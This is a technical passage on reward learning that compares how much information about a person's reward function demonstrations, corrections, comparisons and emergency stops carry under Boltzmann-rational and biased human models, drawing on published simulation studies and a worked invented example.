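Chan and colleagues prove that the difference between how much noisy and perfect behaviour reveal about a reward function can be as large as the prior allows. Their example has one state and two actions. The first action gives a reward of θ, a whole number from 1 to M, and the second gives none. A perfectly rational person always takes the first action, so their policy contains no information about θ. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βθ)), which differs for every θ, so their policy identifies θ exactly and contains all log₂ M bits.

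The paper also proves that in some environments, rational behaviour reveals nothing about θ, while a deterministic planner that doesn't maximise reward can reach the ceiling of |S| log₂ |A| or log₂ M bits, whichever is smaller. In the proof, one action has a positive reward that depends on θ, so a rational person always takes it. The other planner assigns a different policy to each θ, so its policy identifies θ. The paper describes this kind of irrationality as contrived, and the Boltzmann theorem is more relevant to people.

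The Boltzmann theorem is still about the policy, the exact probability of each action, but a machine observes only the actions. With M = 8 and β = 1, the policy carries 3 bits, but a single choice carries 0.09 bits. Distinguishing θ = 7 from θ = 8 takes thousands of observations, because the error rates are one in 1,098 and one in 2,982.

The theorem also requires a known β, because choices alone can't separate β from the scale of the reward. In this example, they reveal only the product βθ. Noise can still reveal relative strengths, which don't depend on the overall scale. In the room with weak and strong tastes, a machine without the value of β might confuse three weak tastes with three strong ones, but it could learn that a user cares more about the rug than about speed.

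The same advantage appears in work on what unlimited data can identify. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, however many demonstrations or comparisons the machine collects. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives how much ambiguity remains for different kinds of demonstrator. The policy of a Boltzmann-rational person with known β leaves two kinds of change to the reward undetectable. Potential shaping adds bonuses that depend only on the states before and after each step and cancel in every choice the person makes. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. The policy of a perfectly rational person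 leaves undetectable every change that keeps the same actions optimal, which includes these two kinds and many more.

### Whether the missing bits matter

A learner may perform perfectly even when demonstrations carry no information about the reward. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) covers the case in which the demonstrator's responses are best under every candidate reward. The learner can then pick the response with the highest total reward across all the candidates. That response must also be best under each of them, so the learner doesn't need to see any demonstrations.

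This works only while the task stays the same. Chan and colleagues construct a case in which one action always leads to a state with reward θ, so a rational person always takes it and reveals nothing about θ. In a changed environment, the only way to reach that state is a gamble that succeeds with probability 2/7 and otherwise loses 1 point. The alternative is a safe action with reward 0. The gamble is worth (2θ − 5)/7 on average, so a machine should take it if θ is 3 or more and refuse it if θ is 2 or less. The threshold changes with the odds, so a machine that has to act well under all odds needs to know θ exactly. It could learn θ from a Boltzmann person's policy in the original environment, but not from a rational person's.

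### Simulated people with known biases

To find out whether this happens outside constructed examples, Chan and colleagues simulated people in 20 random decision problems. Each problem had 10 states and two actions, and each action led to one of two states at random. Leaving any of three particular states gave a reward, and each state's reward had four possible values, so there were 64 candidate reward functions and a prior entropy of 6 bits. The researchers computed the exact posterior from trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps, using the correct model of how the simulated person made decisions. They scored it by log loss, the average of −log P(θ | trajectory) for the true reward parameters θ. With a correct model, log loss equals the remaining entropy, so a lower score means that the trajectory carried more information.

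The study compared a perfectly rational planner with eight kinds of irrational planner, including ones with Boltzmann noise, optimism about chance events, a misjudged ability to control those events, and three forms of short-sightedness. Seven of the eight had at least one parameter setting that revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did. The exception was prospect bias, which distorts the size of gains and losses. The advantage grew with the length of the trajectory. At 30 steps, a strong optimism bias was the most informative, followed by a setting in which people treat all possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, and then by Boltzmann noise with β = 10.

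On a small grid with icy floors, an optimist's move can reveal more about the reward function than a rational person's. Two cells give different rewards, and a hole carries a heavy penalty. In certain cells near the hole, a rational person moves away from it whichever reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a single step reveals which cell has it.

Short-sightedness had a similar effect in a driving simulation with four equally likely rewards, or 2 bits, that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their reward, so their behaviour carried only 0.01 bits. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their behaviour carried 1.00 and 0.81 bits respectively (converted from the natural logarithms in the paper).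 We would expect these values if two of the four rewards led to overtaking at three steps and only one did at five. The drivers did not act randomly, so the researchers had to choose a noise model for the calculation.

The simulations show that rational behaviour is often not the most informative kind, even in environments that nobody designed to make it look bad. They don't show that irrational people are usually more informative. Many settings of the biases, especially extreme ones, were less informative than rational behaviour, and the statistical test used the best setting of each bias, picked from the same runs. The machine also had a correct model of each bias, and the same paper found that using a wrong model can be worse than not learning from the person at all.

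## Why the information in a correction depends on what the person could have changed

A demonstration can carry many bits because the person chooses from many trajectories. With a correction, it is less clear what the person chose from. Suppose a robot is carrying a mug 60 cm above a table and its user pushes the arm down by 10 cm. The robot can infer that the user prefers 50 cm to 60 cm. It might also infer that the user preferred this push to a harder one, a sideways one or no push at all.

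The first inference uses the narrow reading, which Jeon and colleagues call "improvement". Like any comparison, it reveals at most 1 bit. The second uses the wide reading, which they call "correction", and reveals at most log₂ n bits when the person has n options. If the robot can distinguish eight directions and five strengths of push, and not pushing also counts, there are 41 options and the limit is 5.36 bits.

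The narrow reading differs slightly from an ordinary comparison, in which the robot picks both trajectories and then learns which is better. In a correction, the user supplies one of the two, almost always because they like it better, so the robot can predict which will win. But the robot is uncertain which trajectory the user will supply, and the narrow model has no probability for that. The robot can therefore update its belief after a correction, but it can't compute the expected information gain beforehand.

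Recent studies still use the narrow reading. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) define a correction as a change that makes a stretch of behaviour better. They simulated corrections by restarting their best expert policies from the same state, so the corrected behaviour was probably close to the best available, but they trained the reward model only on the fact that it was better than the original. Larian and colleagues also get one inequality from each correction. In their simulations with few queries, this is partly why corrections shrink the feasible region less than demonstrations do.

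### From a push to a trajectory

Under the wide reading, the robot has to work out the reward of every possible push. For the push the user gave, Jeon and colleagues evaluate the trajectory closest to the robot's own, ξ_R, that passes through the pushed point and keeps the same start and end. This is the trajectory ξ with the smallest distance

‖ξ − ξ_R‖²_A

where the matrix A defines how to measure distance. The robot then does the same for the pushes the user didn't give, and the Boltzmann model compares the rewards of the resulting trajectories.

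The choice of A determines how a push at one point changes the rest of the path. If a person pushes the middle point of a five-point path by 10 cm, ordinary Euclidean distance adds up the squared displacements, so the closest path moves only the middle point. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, point out that this merely teleports one point. They instead use a distance that penalises differences between neighbouring displacements. The penalty for the sudden jump is then 10² + 10² = 200. With the endpoints fixed, the smallest possible penalty is 4 × 5² = 100, for displacements of 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0 cm, so the push becomes a smooth detour.

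With a different A, the same push would change other parts of the path and perhaps other features. If a laptop lies below the second point, only the smooth detour changes the mug's distance from the laptop. The number of bits a push provides therefore depends on A as well as on the choice set.

### What the size of a push reveals

In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, started from the wide reading. Their user picks a force from all those they could apply at that moment. The robot converts the force into an intended trajectory ξ_H, to which the model gives a probability proportional to

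exp(θ · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

Φ is the total of each feature along the trajectory, and λ sets how much the user dislikes the effort of pushing. (β is 1 here.) To get an actual probability, the robot would have to divide by the total over every trajectory the user might have wanted, which takes too long while someone is holding its arm. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate that total from the region around ξ_R. This leaves

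exp(θ · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

and only two trajectories remain. The robot then shifts its estimate of θ in the direction Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R), raising the weights of features that the push increased. The method begins with the wide reading and ends close to the narrow one.

A case with one feature shows what the approximation loses. Suppose a push of size d changes the feature by g × d. If the total over all pushes stays in the formula, the probability of d is proportional to

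exp(−λ(d − gθ/2λ)²)

This is a bell curve centred on gθ/2λ. A user who cares twice as much about the feature pushes twice as far on average, so the size of the push reveals the size of the weight. When a push increases the feature, the approximate formula instead keeps rising with θ, so a larger weight always fits the push better, and only the prior keeps the estimate finite.

The bell curve also gives a count of bits. If the robot's uncertainty about θ is Gaussian with variance P, the push carries

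½ log₂(1 + g²P/2λ) bits

The information is 1 bit when g²P = 6λ and zero when g = 0. Users who dislike effort more (a larger λ) reveal less, because their preferences have less effect on how far they push.

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, go further than the wide reading. They first describe a correction as any improvement on the robot's trajectory, but their model assumes that the user is aiming for the best trajectory and misses by some random error. As they acknowledge, this makes a correction equivalent to a noisy demonstration. In the mug example, the robot would conclude that the ideal height is about 50 cm. That conclusion is wrong if the user wanted 20 cm and stopped pushing early, although 50 cm is still better than 60 cm.

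Losey and O'Malley use a Kalman filter, which tracks a best estimate of θ and a covariance matrix that describes the uncertainty. The covariance after a correction doesn't depend on which correction the user gives, so the robot can calculate it beforehand. They use this to choose where the robot should start, or where to put the laptop in a virtual scene, so that the next correction removes as much uncertainty as possible.

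*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) takes a position between the narrow and wide readings. The robot generates random smooth variations of the corrected segment, then learns a reward under which the correction scores higher than both these variations and the robot's original segment. This assumes that the user could have made a slightly different correction and chose not to. Mehta and Losey don't apply this assumption to comparisons, since someone who picks the better of two trajectories may still like a third one more.

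### Features that no change affects

If a feature has the same value under every option, it contributes the same factor to the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula. That factor cancels, so the correction reveals nothing about the feature's weight, even if the user makes no errors. In Jeon and colleagues' grid with the rug, every correction ends at the goal because the method for converting pushes keeps the endpoints fixed. Unlike a demonstration, a correction there reveals nothing about how much the user values the goal.

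Features that always change together cause a related problem. Losey and O'Malley describe a user who pushes a cup of coffee away from a laptop near a table. The push moves the cup away from both, so the robot may learn to avoid the table too, even if the user wants the coffee carried there. The robot needs a correction that changes only one of these distances.

A push may also change a feature by accident, as when someone lowering a mug also tilts it. Losey and colleagues propose a learning rule that assumes the user meant to change only one feature at a time. It updates only the weight of the feature the user most probably meant to change. This prevents some false inferences, but it discards information when the user meant to change two features at once.

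The robot may also lack the relevant feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) gives the example of a robot that considers only the distance from the table, while its user pushes to keep a mug upright. Bobu and colleagues observe in *Learning Under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) that such a push isn't the best way to achieve any of the objectives the robot is considering. The robot can detect this only by comparing the push with alternatives. Without that comparison, a push that happens to lower the mug looks like ordinary evidence about height. The robot in the 2020 paper estimates a low β for a push it can't explain, so it learns little from it.

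A person's choice to correct a robot can supply information that the correction itself lacks if they could have given another kind of feedback. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot heading for a goal in an area with lava, and a user who could either correct it or switch it off. Correcting the robot instead of switching it off reveals that reaching the goal matters to the user. The robot learned more when it took this choice into account, but it did badly when it assumed the choice was deliberate and the user had actually chosen at random.

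### Corrections in the room

In the room with three yes/no tastes, suppose the robot proposes the committed route (+, +, +). The user can flip one feature or leave the route alone, so there are four options and the user's choice can reveal at most 2 bits. At infinite β, the one user in eight whose tastes all match leaves the route alone. The three in eight with a single mismatch flip that feature. The others have two or three equally good flips and pick one at random.

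The robot therefore assigns probability 1/8 to no change and 7/24 to each flip, so H(answer) is 1.93 bits. The random picks add 1 bit of noise for users with two mismatches and 1.58 bits for those with three, which averages 0.57 bits over all users. Subtracting this noise from H(answer) shows that the answer gives 1.36 bits about θ.

At β = 1 the user also makes mistakes:

| Mismatches in the proposed route | Share of users | Leave it alone | Fix a mismatch | Break a match | Noise in bits |
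|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 71% | – | 29% | 1.32 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 12% | 85% | 3% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 6% | 93% | 1% | 1.34 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4% | 96% | – | 1.77 |

H(answer) is now 1.97 bits and the average noise is 1.17, so the correction carries 0.80 bits.

Suppose this user flips the rug feature. Under the narrow reading, the probability that the user's taste about the rug is the opposite of what the robot assumed rises to 88%. The probabilities for the window and speed don't change, and the robot's uncertainty falls by 0.47 bits. Under the wide reading, the probability for the rug rises to 94%. The probability that the route also goes against the user's taste about the window falls from 50% to 36%, because a user with both complaints might have flipped the window feature instead. The probability for speed falls by the same amount, and the robot's total uncertainty falls by 0.80 bits.

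The wide reading treats the flip as one choice among four options, which supports 94% confidence about the rug. A robot that instead added up three narrow readings, treating the flip as independent comparisons against no change and against each of the other two flips, would become 98% sure, which is too confident because the user made only one choice.

Ties lose so much information here because all tastes are equally strong. If the strengths varied continuously, and all three came from the same distribution, an error-free user would flip the mismatch that bothered them most. With no ties, the correction would carry all 1.93 bits. The extra 0.57 bits would be about relative strength, which an error-free demonstration in this room doesn't reveal at all.

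Taking away an option can barely reduce the information in one correction and still limit what many corrections can reveal. If the user couldn't change the route's distance from the window, an error-free correction would carry 1.31 bits instead of 1.36. But no number of such corrections would yield more than 2 of the 3 bits, because none of them would reveal the user's preference about the window.

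### What leaving the trajectory alone reveals

At infinite β, a user who leaves the proposed route alone reveals all three tastes (3 bits), while a flip reveals only 1.12 bits. At β = 1, leaving the route alone raises the probability that it matches every taste from 12.5% to 55% and reduces the robot's uncertainty by 0.79 bits.

A robot that updates only when someone pushes it misses the information in the absence of a push. In the method of Bajcsy and colleagues, ξ_H and ξ_R are the same when the user doesn't push, so the estimate of θ doesn't change however long the user watches without intervening. In the room, a robot that ignored the absence of a correction would gain an average of 0.98 bits from an error-free user instead of 1.36.

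The robot should still be cautious about treating an uncorrected route as approved, because the user may not have been watching or may have decided that a small improvement wasn't worth the effort. If a flip takes 1 point of effort at β = 1, the user leaves the route alone 28% of the time instead of 16%, and the average information falls from 0.80 to 0.71 bits even if the robot knows how much effort a flip takes. If it doesn't know, it will mistake some of the user's reluctance for approval. If a flip takes more than 2 points of effort, an error-free user never corrects anything and the robot learns nothing.

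When corrections take no effort and the user makes no errors, the robot can propose the corrected route again and wait for another change. The user fixes one mismatch per round, and if they leave a route alone, every feature in it must match their tastes. On average, the robot identifies all three tastes in 2.4 rounds, while error-free comparisons take three.

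## Why the ranking reverses as the person becomes noisier

An error-free user in the room reveals most with a demonstration and least with a comparison. All three kinds of query reveal less as β falls, but the demonstration drops from first place to last:

| β | Demonstration | Correction | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
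| 2 | 2.31 | 1.23 | 0.90 |
| infinite | 3 | 1.36 | 1 |

The comparison here is between two opposite committed routes, since no other pair gives more information, and the correction uses the wide reading. The room is an invented example, and its figures come from direct calculation with the Boltzmann formula, not from an experiment or published study.

Comparisons reveal the most when β is below about 0.4, corrections when it is between about 0.4 and 1.3, and demonstrations when it is above about 1.3. Demonstrations reveal more than comparisons once β exceeds about 1.1.

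Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal between demonstrations and comparisons in simulated gridworlds, and they call it surprising. A demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories, so one might expect it always to reveal more than a comparison. The table uses the same β for every query, so the reversal doesn't depend on people being worse at performing a task than at judging it.

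### The low-β approximation

When β is small, the Boltzmann formula simplifies enough to show what determines the ranking. Suppose the choice set has n options, and let d(c) be the reward of option c minus the average reward of the set. Since exp(x) is close to 1 + x for small x,

P(c | θ) ≈ (1/n) [1 + β d(c)]

The machine doesn't know θ, so its prediction P(c) has the same form, with d(c) replaced by its average over the candidate rewards. The two distributions are nearly the same, and the information is the average divergence between them:

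information = average over θ of Σ P(c | θ) ln [P(c | θ) / P(c)]

(The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats; one nat is 1.44 bits.) *Linear Information Coupling Problems* (2012) gives the expansion needed here. For two nearby distributions, the first-order terms cancel because both sets of probabilities sum to 1, and the sum is approximately

½ Σ [P(c | θ) − P(c)]² / P(c)

The difference in the bracket is β/n times the amount by which d(c) departs from its average over θ, and P(c) is close to 1/n. Substituting both and averaging over θ turns the squared departures into variances:

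information ≈ (β²/2) × average over options of Var[d(c)]

The variance is taken across candidate rewards, so an option contributes only if how good it is relative to the rest of the set depends on θ. An option that is equally good, or equally bad, under every candidate contributes nothing.

In a comparison with reward difference Δ, the two options lie Δ/2 above and Δ/2 below their average. Each has variance Var(Δ)/4, so

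information ≈ β² Var(Δ) / 8

*Information capacity in the weak-signal approximation* (Kostal, 2010) shows that when a communication channel's signal is weak compared with its noise, as in some sensory neurons, the information is half the trace of the product of the Fisher information matrix and the covariance matrix of the input. For a Boltzmann choice with a linear reward, the input is θ, and the Fisher information at low β is β² times the covariance of the features across the choice set. The formula thus separates the machine's uncertainty about θ from the spread of the options the person can choose.

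In the room, the three tastes are independent and each has variance 1, so only the spread of the options matters. For the opposite routes, each feature is +1 in one and −1 in the other, so the variances of the three features add up to 3. The total is 2.25 for the four options of a correction and 0.375 for a demonstration, where 56 of the 64 routes are at the centre.

| Query | Spread of the options | Approximate bits | Approximation at β = 0.25 | Exact value at β = 0.25 |
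|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.375 | 0.27 β² | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Correction | 2.25 | 1.62 β² | 0.101 | 0.096 |
| Comparison | 3 | 2.16 β² | 0.135 | 0.111 |

At low β, halving β divides the information from each of the three kinds of query by four. The comparison therefore stays about eight times as informative as the demonstration, however noisy the user becomes. The approximation only works while β times the reward gaps is small. At β = 1 it gives 2.16 bits for the comparison, which is impossible.

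Kostal also shows that the overlap between two weak signals about the same quantity is of fourth order, so it shrinks much faster than the signals do as they weaken. The information from a very noisy person's early answers is therefore nearly additive. Ten comparisons at β = 0.1 yield close to 0.2 bits, and ten demonstrations yield about 0.03.

### The machine has to choose the pair

The low-β formula also shows how good a pair has to be to beat a demonstration. The average squared deviation from a mean is half the average squared difference between two random draws. Applied to the options in a demonstration, this gives

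information ≈ (β²/4) × average Var(Δ) over random pairs of trajectories

This is twice the information in a comparison between two trajectories drawn at random. So at low β, a comparison reveals more than a demonstration only if the variance of its reward difference is more than twice the average over random pairs. In the room, that average is 0.75 (allowing the same route to be drawn twice), and the variance for the opposite pair is 12.

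A robot that picks two different routes at random for the person to compare gets 0.008 bits from the comparison at β = 0.25, less than half of what a demonstration gives. At β = 1 it gets 0.07 bits from a comparison and 0.49 from a demonstration. Most random pairs consist of two neutral routes, and the person is equally likely to choose either.

Larian and colleagues found a related problem even when the feedback contained no errors. In a grid with lava, a machine that learned from randomly drawn comparisons did worse than one that learned from emergency stops, where the person halts the robot. The stops clustered around moments when the robot was about to enter the lava, while random pairs rarely differed in whether they touched it. Making the person noisier would not fix this weakness in random comparisons.

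The best questions for a noisy user also differ from the best ones for a careful user. Two committed routes that differ in two features make a poor pair at infinite β, but at β = 0.25 the user's choice between them provides 0.08 bits, against 0.04 for routes that differ in one feature. For users whose reward functions don't make the two differences cancel, the reward gap between the routes is twice as large, and a noisy user chooses the better route more reliably when the gap is large.

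### Taking the neutral routes away

Without the 56 neutral routes, a demonstration carries 0.13 bits at β = 0.25 and 1.42 bits at β = 1, and it is more informative than the comparison at every β above zero. The spread of the options is 3 for both, so the low-β formula gives them the same value, and the demonstration's advantage comes only from terms the formula omits. The neutral routes therefore account for the entire advantage of comparisons at low β in the room.

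| Neutral routes in the room | Crossover |
|---|---|
| 0 | none: the demonstration always leads |
| 8 | 0.5 |
| 56 | 1.1 |
| 560 | 1.9 |

Even with only one neutral route, comparisons reveal the most when β is low enough. Once there are many neutral routes, each tenfold increase in their number raises the crossover value of β by about 0.77. The Boltzmann formula gives the user's best route a weight of e^(3β) and each neutral route a weight of 1, so β has to grow with the logarithm of the number of neutral routes for the best route to stay equally likely to be chosen.

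This makes the crossover depend on how the designer counts options, which is a weak point of the Boltzmann model. If the left and right routes around an obstacle are equally good, the model gives each a probability of 1/2. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand route lowers the probability of going left to 1/4. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this prediction online. When people saw one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people saw the same left-hand route and three on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of them would go left, but 41% did.

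LESS, the alternative that Bobu and colleagues propose, divides each trajectory's weight by the density of similar trajectories, so that near-copies together get about the weight of one option. LESS predicted 47.5%. The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction, although with so few people, the lack of a significant difference is weak support for LESS.

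The neutral routes in the room have identical features, so this approach counts them as one option. A demonstration at β = 1 then carries 1.37 bits instead of 0.49, and the crossover falls from 1.1 to 0.2, although the room, the user's tastes and β are unchanged. A designer who counts thousands of slightly different paths as separate options will conclude that demonstrations from noisy people reveal almost nothing. That conclusion may be wrong if people first choose roughly which way to go and then pick a particular path.

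### Extreme and cautious options

The room has only one type of uninformative option and always the same three tastes. In an appendix, Ghosal and colleagues analyse a toy model where the number of weakly informative options and the number of things a person might care about can both vary. The reward has N possible directions, and the person likes or dislikes exactly one of them, so there are 2N equally likely rewards and log₂(2N) bits to learn.

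Each direction has two extreme options, one for each sign, and 2K cautious options, K for each sign. Their rewards are:

| Option | Matches the person's sign | Has the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme, in the person's direction | R₁ | −R₁ |
| Cautious, in the person's direction | R₂ | −R₂ |
| Any option in another direction | R₃ | R₃ |

with R₁ > R₂ > R₃ > 0. A demonstration is a choice among all 2N(K + 1) options. A comparison offers the two extreme options of one direction.

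The comparison asks about the right direction with probability 1/N. Otherwise both options are worth R₃ and the answer is a coin toss. The working identity then gives

information = (1/N) × [1 − h(σ(2βR₁))]

where h is the binary entropy and σ the logistic function.

When N = 1, the comparison always tests the right direction. A demonstrator who takes an extreme option reveals 1 − h(σ(2βR₁)) bits, the same as the comparison, but one who takes a cautious option reveals only 1 − h(σ(2βR₂)). The demonstration carries a weighted average of these two amounts. The comparison removes the cautious options, so it carries more information at every finite β above zero, as long as K is positive. At infinite β, both carry 1 bit. If R₁ = 3, R₂ = 2, K = 10 and β = 0.5, the comparison carries 0.72 bits and the demonstration 0.51.

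With more directions, the comparison is usually about something the person doesn't care about. An error-free demonstrator always picks the matching extreme option, which reveals the direction and the sign. With eight directions, the demonstration then carries 4 bits and the comparison 1/8 of a bit.

Ghosal and colleagues plot one example, in which the lead passes from comparisons to demonstrations near β = 1. Evaluating their formulas with R₁ = 3, R₂ = 2 and R₃ = 1 shows how far N and K can move that point:

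| Directions (N) | Cautious options per direction (2K) | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | none: the comparison leads at every finite β |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.7 |

More cautious options raise the crossover and more directions lower it, as the paper explains, but both effects level off quickly here. With two directions, the crossover stays below 0.93 however many cautious options there are, because a cautious choice still gives some information about the direction and the sign. In the room, the neutral routes give no information, so the crossover can rise without limit.

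The crossover changes a lot when a second direction is added, but only a little as the number rises from two to eight. Each new direction makes a comparison more likely to miss what the person cares about, but it also adds 2(K + 1) options that are irrelevant to most people, and a noisy demonstrator often picks one of them. With 20 cautious options per direction, the crossover settles at about 0.7 as N grows.

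The formula above covers only pairs within one direction. A comparison can also pair an extreme option from one direction with an extreme option from another, and the answer is then informative if the person cares about either direction. At infinite β such a pair gives 2/N bits, twice as much as a pair within one direction. Ghosal and colleagues note that leaving these pairs out gives a lower bound on the best comparison, and they don't consider this much of a limitation. However, with two directions and 20 cautious options in each, including these pairs moves the crossover from 0.8 to 1.2.

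Comparisons do not always reveal more than demonstrations when the person is very noisy. Suppose R₁ = 3, R₂ = 2.9 and R₃ = 2.8, again with two directions and 20 cautious options in each. Options with the wrong sign in the person's own direction are now terrible, and all the others are about equally good. The demonstration reveals more at β = 0.1, with 0.036 bits against 0.031. The comparison reveals more at β = 1, with 0.49 bits against 0.41, and the demonstration does again at very high β, with 2 bits against at most 1. The condition on random pairs explains the first of these two crossovers: no pair of options has a reward difference that varies more than twice as much as the average, so the machine gains nothing by choosing the pair.

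### What moves the crossover

The crossover rises when the task has many options that provide little information about θ, and when the machine can find two trajectories with a large difference in reward whose order is reversed under different candidate reward functions. It falls when there are more separate preferences to learn, because one demonstration can reflect several of them, while one comparison provides at most 1 bit.

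The crossover also depends on the units of the reward. With θ scaled to length 1, as in the experiments of Ghosal and colleagues, the crossover in the room is 1.9 instead of 1.1. A threshold from one paper therefore can't be used as a rule for another task. Even a designer who has computed the right threshold still needs a calibration reward to find the user's β on the same scale.

The crossover changes during a single conversation because it depends on what the robot has already learned. Once the robot has learned one of the three tastes, the crossover rises from 1.1 to 1.3. Once it has learned two, only one bit is missing, and a comparison that isolates the third taste reveals more than a demonstration at every finite β, for the same reason as in the toy model with N = 1. At β = 2, for example, a demonstration initially reveals 2.31 bits and a comparison 0.90. After the robot has learned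 two tastes, the demonstration reveals 0.77 bits and the comparison 0.87.

This is an argument for a common recipe, in which the robot collects demonstrations first and then refines its estimate with comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues defend the recipe with a theorem, which states that demonstrations followed by actively chosen comparisons yield at least as much information as the reverse order. The reasoning is that the person gives the demonstration without the robot choosing anything, so its content doesn't depend on when it comes, whereas the robot can aim its questions better after seeing it. (For a long series of questions the proof is less secure, because it relies on greedy choices.)

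The theorem is about how to order data that the robot will collect anyway. It would hold even if the demonstration carried almost no information, so it gives no reason to ask for a demonstration instead of another comparison. In the room, a user with β below about 0.98 takes a committed route less than a third of the time. A demonstration from such a user carries less information than the best available comparison, whatever the robot has already learned, so a robot choosing between the two should ask for comparisons from the start.

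## What simulated experiments found

Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations in two situations. If the person often makes errors, a comparison may reveal more from the first question. If the person makes no errors, demonstrations usually reveal more at first but soon add little, while comparisons remain useful. Each of the main simulation studies tests only one of these situations, so their recommendations about what to ask for can seem to conflict.

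### One question at many levels of noise

Ghosal and colleagues varied the noise in a simulation where a person crosses a 10-by-10 grid towards a goal in the bottom right corner. Each cell has one of four colours, and the reward function gives each colour a value. The machine starts with 1,000 candidate sets of these four values.

The machine requests a demonstration by picking a starting cell and a comparison by picking two trajectories. The study also included emergency stops. At each value of β, the researchers looked for the most informative query of each type, using the same β for all three. The best comparison gave more information than the best demonstration at low β and less at high β. The researchers plot this result but don't list the underlying values.

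Two features of the calculation probably favour demonstrations:

- The information gain is exact for comparisons, but for demonstrations it is an average over a small number of simulated ones. Such an average is right in the long run, but picking the start with the highest average also picks up lucky samples.
- There are far too many pairs of trajectories to check. With four moves and 25 steps, the length Ghosal and colleagues used when they tested people, there are about 10¹⁵ sequences of moves. The best pair that any search finds may therefore be worse than the best pair that exists.

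Neither of these can explain why comparisons led at low β. They could have made the crossover look lower than it is.

The simulated person followed the Boltzmann model exactly, and the machine had the correct value of β. The plot also covers only one query of each type, so it doesn't show which type would be best after ten answers.

The figures for emergency stops depend on the choice set, as they do for corrections. Ghosal and colleagues let the person halt the robot at any step, so a stop on a 25-step trajectory has 26 options and can reveal up to 4.7 bits. Larian and colleagues model a stop as a choice between halting at one set moment and letting the robot continue, so it can reveal at most 1 bit.

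### Ten questions without errors

Jeon and colleagues varied the number of questions instead. They used eight grids of 25 by 25 cells and a reward function with three weights, for the amounts of red, green and blue in each cell. The machine asked its questions in four of the grids, each with ten start and goal pairs, and the researchers kept the other four for testing. One version of the machine could ask only for demonstrations, another only for comparisons, and a third could choose either for each question. Each version asked ten questions, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 true rewards.

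The simulated person never made a mistake, so the experiment can't test whether noise changes the ranking.

Demonstrations shrank the feasible region quickly, but after a few questions it shrank little further. Comparisons worked more slowly but left a smaller region in the end. The machine that could use both asked for demonstrations early and comparisons later. It reached a smaller region than demonstrations alone did, in fewer questions than comparisons alone needed.

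The combination also had lower regret than demonstrations alone in the four test grids, so the extra precision was useful in new surroundings. Regret is the reward a robot loses by acting on one of the remaining candidates instead of the true reward function. Jeon and colleagues take the lower regret as support for two earlier systems, one for Atari games and one for robot motion, whose designers had decided in advance to start with demonstrations and finish with comparisons.

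The timing of the machine's switch to comparisons is harder to interpret, because its selection rule didn't measure bits. It scored each possible demonstration by the average size of the feasible region afterwards, but each possible comparison by the size after the less helpful of the two answers. If a comparison would leave 70% of the candidates after one answer and 30% after the other, the rule scores it at 70%, although the average is 58%. This makes comparisons look worse than they are and delays the switch.

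Using size instead of entropy can have the opposite effect. Suppose 70% of the candidates share one best route, and the remaining 30% are split equally among thirty other routes. A demonstration would leave 49% of the candidates on average, almost the same as the 50% left by a comparison that divides them evenly. But the demonstration provides 2.35 bits of information and the comparison only 1. A machine that maximised information gain would therefore stay with demonstrations, while under the rule used in the experiment the two options score almost the same.

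### How demonstrations run out

The same pattern appears in the version of the room with weak and strong tastes. There, H(θ) is 6 bits, and an error-free user's demonstrations never reveal more than the three signs. Suppose a strong taste counts twice as much as a weak one.

Comparisons can go further. Once the robot knows the signs, it can offer one route that suits the user on the rug but not the window, and another that suits them on the window but not the rug. If one taste is strong and the other weak, the choice reveals which is which. If they are equally strong, which happens half the time, the user picks at random. The answer is therefore worth 0.5 bits. With each further question chosen to give the most information, the running totals are:

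| Questions answered | Demonstrations only | Comparisons only | One demonstration, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.95 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.32 |

Comparisons alone catch up after three questions and reveal more after four. With enough questions, the information they reveal approaches 5.75 bits. They cannot reveal the last quarter of a bit because a user with three weak tastes gives the same answers as one with three strong tastes when both answer without error.

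This example has no noise, so its reversal has a different cause from the reversal in the experiment by Ghosal and colleagues. Demonstrations stop being informative once the remaining candidates agree on the best route, even if they rank the other routes differently. Jeon and colleagues added noise to the planning to generate trajectories that were not the best under any candidate. Their machine could use these trajectories in comparisons to ask about the other rankings.

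### From five questions to infinitely many

Larian and colleagues tested a wider range of budgets, again with error-free answers. Their grid had white and grey cells, so θ had only two weights. With five randomly chosen queries of each type, demonstrations left the smallest feasible region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

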